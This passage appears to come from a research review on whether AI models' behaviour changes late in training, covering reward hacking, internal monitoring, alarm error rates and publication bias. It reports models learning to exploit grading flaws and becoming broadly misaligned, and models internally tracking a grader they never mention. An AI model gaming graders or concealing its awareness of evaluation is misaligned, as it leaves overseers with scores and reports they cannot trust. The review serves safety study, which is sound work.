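The same kind of competition can remove good behaviour. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Its equations show that training can make a correct method less likely if it is harder or less general than the other methods it competes with. A model could keep the same score on easy problems while gradually ceasing to use a method that only certain hard problems need. An evaluator would notice the loss only by testing the model on those problems or by tracking the variety of methods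 it uses.

Learning to cheat may also affect behaviour outside the tasks where the model cheats. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in real coding environments from the company's production work, with the help of synthetic documents. The models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in the grading. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they became strongly and consistently misaligned, well beyond the cheating itself. If this happens in an ordinary run, a test of honesty or cooperation could give steady results for a long time and then change because the model has learned to cheat on coding tasks.

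In the same post's attempt with reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to cheat in some settings and could sometimes find new ways to cheat in unfamiliar ones, but it did not become broadly misaligned. So learning to cheat doesn't always change a model's other behaviour, and the preparatory documents may be part of why it did at Anthropic. The first sign of cheating doesn't prove that other behaviour is about to change, but it would be sensible to repeat the other tests then.

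Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat. Cheating was associated with more reward-seeking in both. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

### Looking for a warning inside the model

Several of these studies found internal measurements that changed while visible results stayed flat, or before anyone would have noticed a problem. Højmark and colleagues cite two more from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, the internal difference between environments where cheating was easy and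 those where it was hard grew during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned, which suggests that the model was using that information.

To show that a measure gives early warning, an evaluator would also have to fix a rule in advance, such as "raise an alarm if α falls below 2", apply it to many runs, and count the late changes it missed and the alarms that no change followed. None of the studies described here reports such error rates. Prakash and Martin come closest, because their run with weight decay shows how the measures behave when accuracy holds up. But a rule that correctly raises no alarm in one steady run could still raise false alarms in most others.

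The rates matter because late changes may be rare. Suppose 1% of runs have one, and a rule detects 90% of them but also raises an alarm in 5% of steady runs. Among 10,000 runs, there would be 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of alarms would be correct, so an alarm would mainly be a reason to run more tests. Of the 9,415 runs without an alarm, 10 would still have a late change, or about 0.1%, which is a tenth of the original risk.

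That would be useful even without a certificate. But the reduction depends on the rule working as well on the developer's model as on the runs researchers used to measure its error rates. A rule can easily fail to transfer, as the digit and addition networks show, because α moved in opposite directions in the two before or during the collapse.

### What the evidence implies about frequency

Counting published cases would overstate how often behaviour changes late in training, because researchers are more likely to write about a run with a striking change than a steady one. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs change late, and that researchers publish half of those but only 1% of the others. The literature would then contain five runs that changed late and about ten that stayed steady. A reader who took these as typical would estimate that one run in three changes late, when the true rate is one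 in a hundred.

Small networks add to this bias. They need so little compute that researchers can train them for thousands of times longer than it takes to fit the data; Prakash and Martin's run took about 11 hours on one graphics card. Nobody is likely to do the same with a large language model. Small networks also often learn a single task from a small set of examples, the setting in which Power and colleagues saw the longest delays.

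Other biases make late changes look rarer than they are. Developers normally stop training long before step 10 million, so they never see changes that would have happened later. Widely spaced checkpoints miss brief failures, and average scores hide changes in single behaviours. Companies have the most complete records of large reinforcement learning runs but publish few of them. In the study of o3, for example, outsiders can see results from only four checkpoints of a run that must have had many more steps.

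The rate also depends on what one counts. If each of 10,000 behaviours had a 0.01% chance of a late change, and the changes were independent, 63% of runs would have at least one. A developer could reasonably expect any particular behaviour to stay the same, but would usually be wrong to promise that nothing would change. Studies that report the stability of an average can therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same model from studies that search a whole run for any interesting change.

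The evidence suggests that overall scores seldom change sharply late in a single stage of ordinary pretraining. *PolyPythias* supports this most directly, and Li and colleagues, who were looking for grokking, found no sudden overall jump. A change is probably much more likely when a new stage begins. Reinforcement learning deserves less trust than pretraining because the few available studies disagree about how it affects a model's motives. There is no good estimate of how likely a particular safety behaviour is to change after it has passed fifteen tests.

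Researchers could use the public checkpoints of the original Pythia models to record how often behaviour changes after it appears settled. For each model and each of several thousand test questions, they could find the first fifteen consecutive checkpoints with the same result, then record how long the result took to change, if it did. This would give the developer a rate for small changes in pretraining, and steady and unsteady cases on which to test possible warning signs. Refusals would need a similar record from post-training, where the open models have far fewer public checkpoints.
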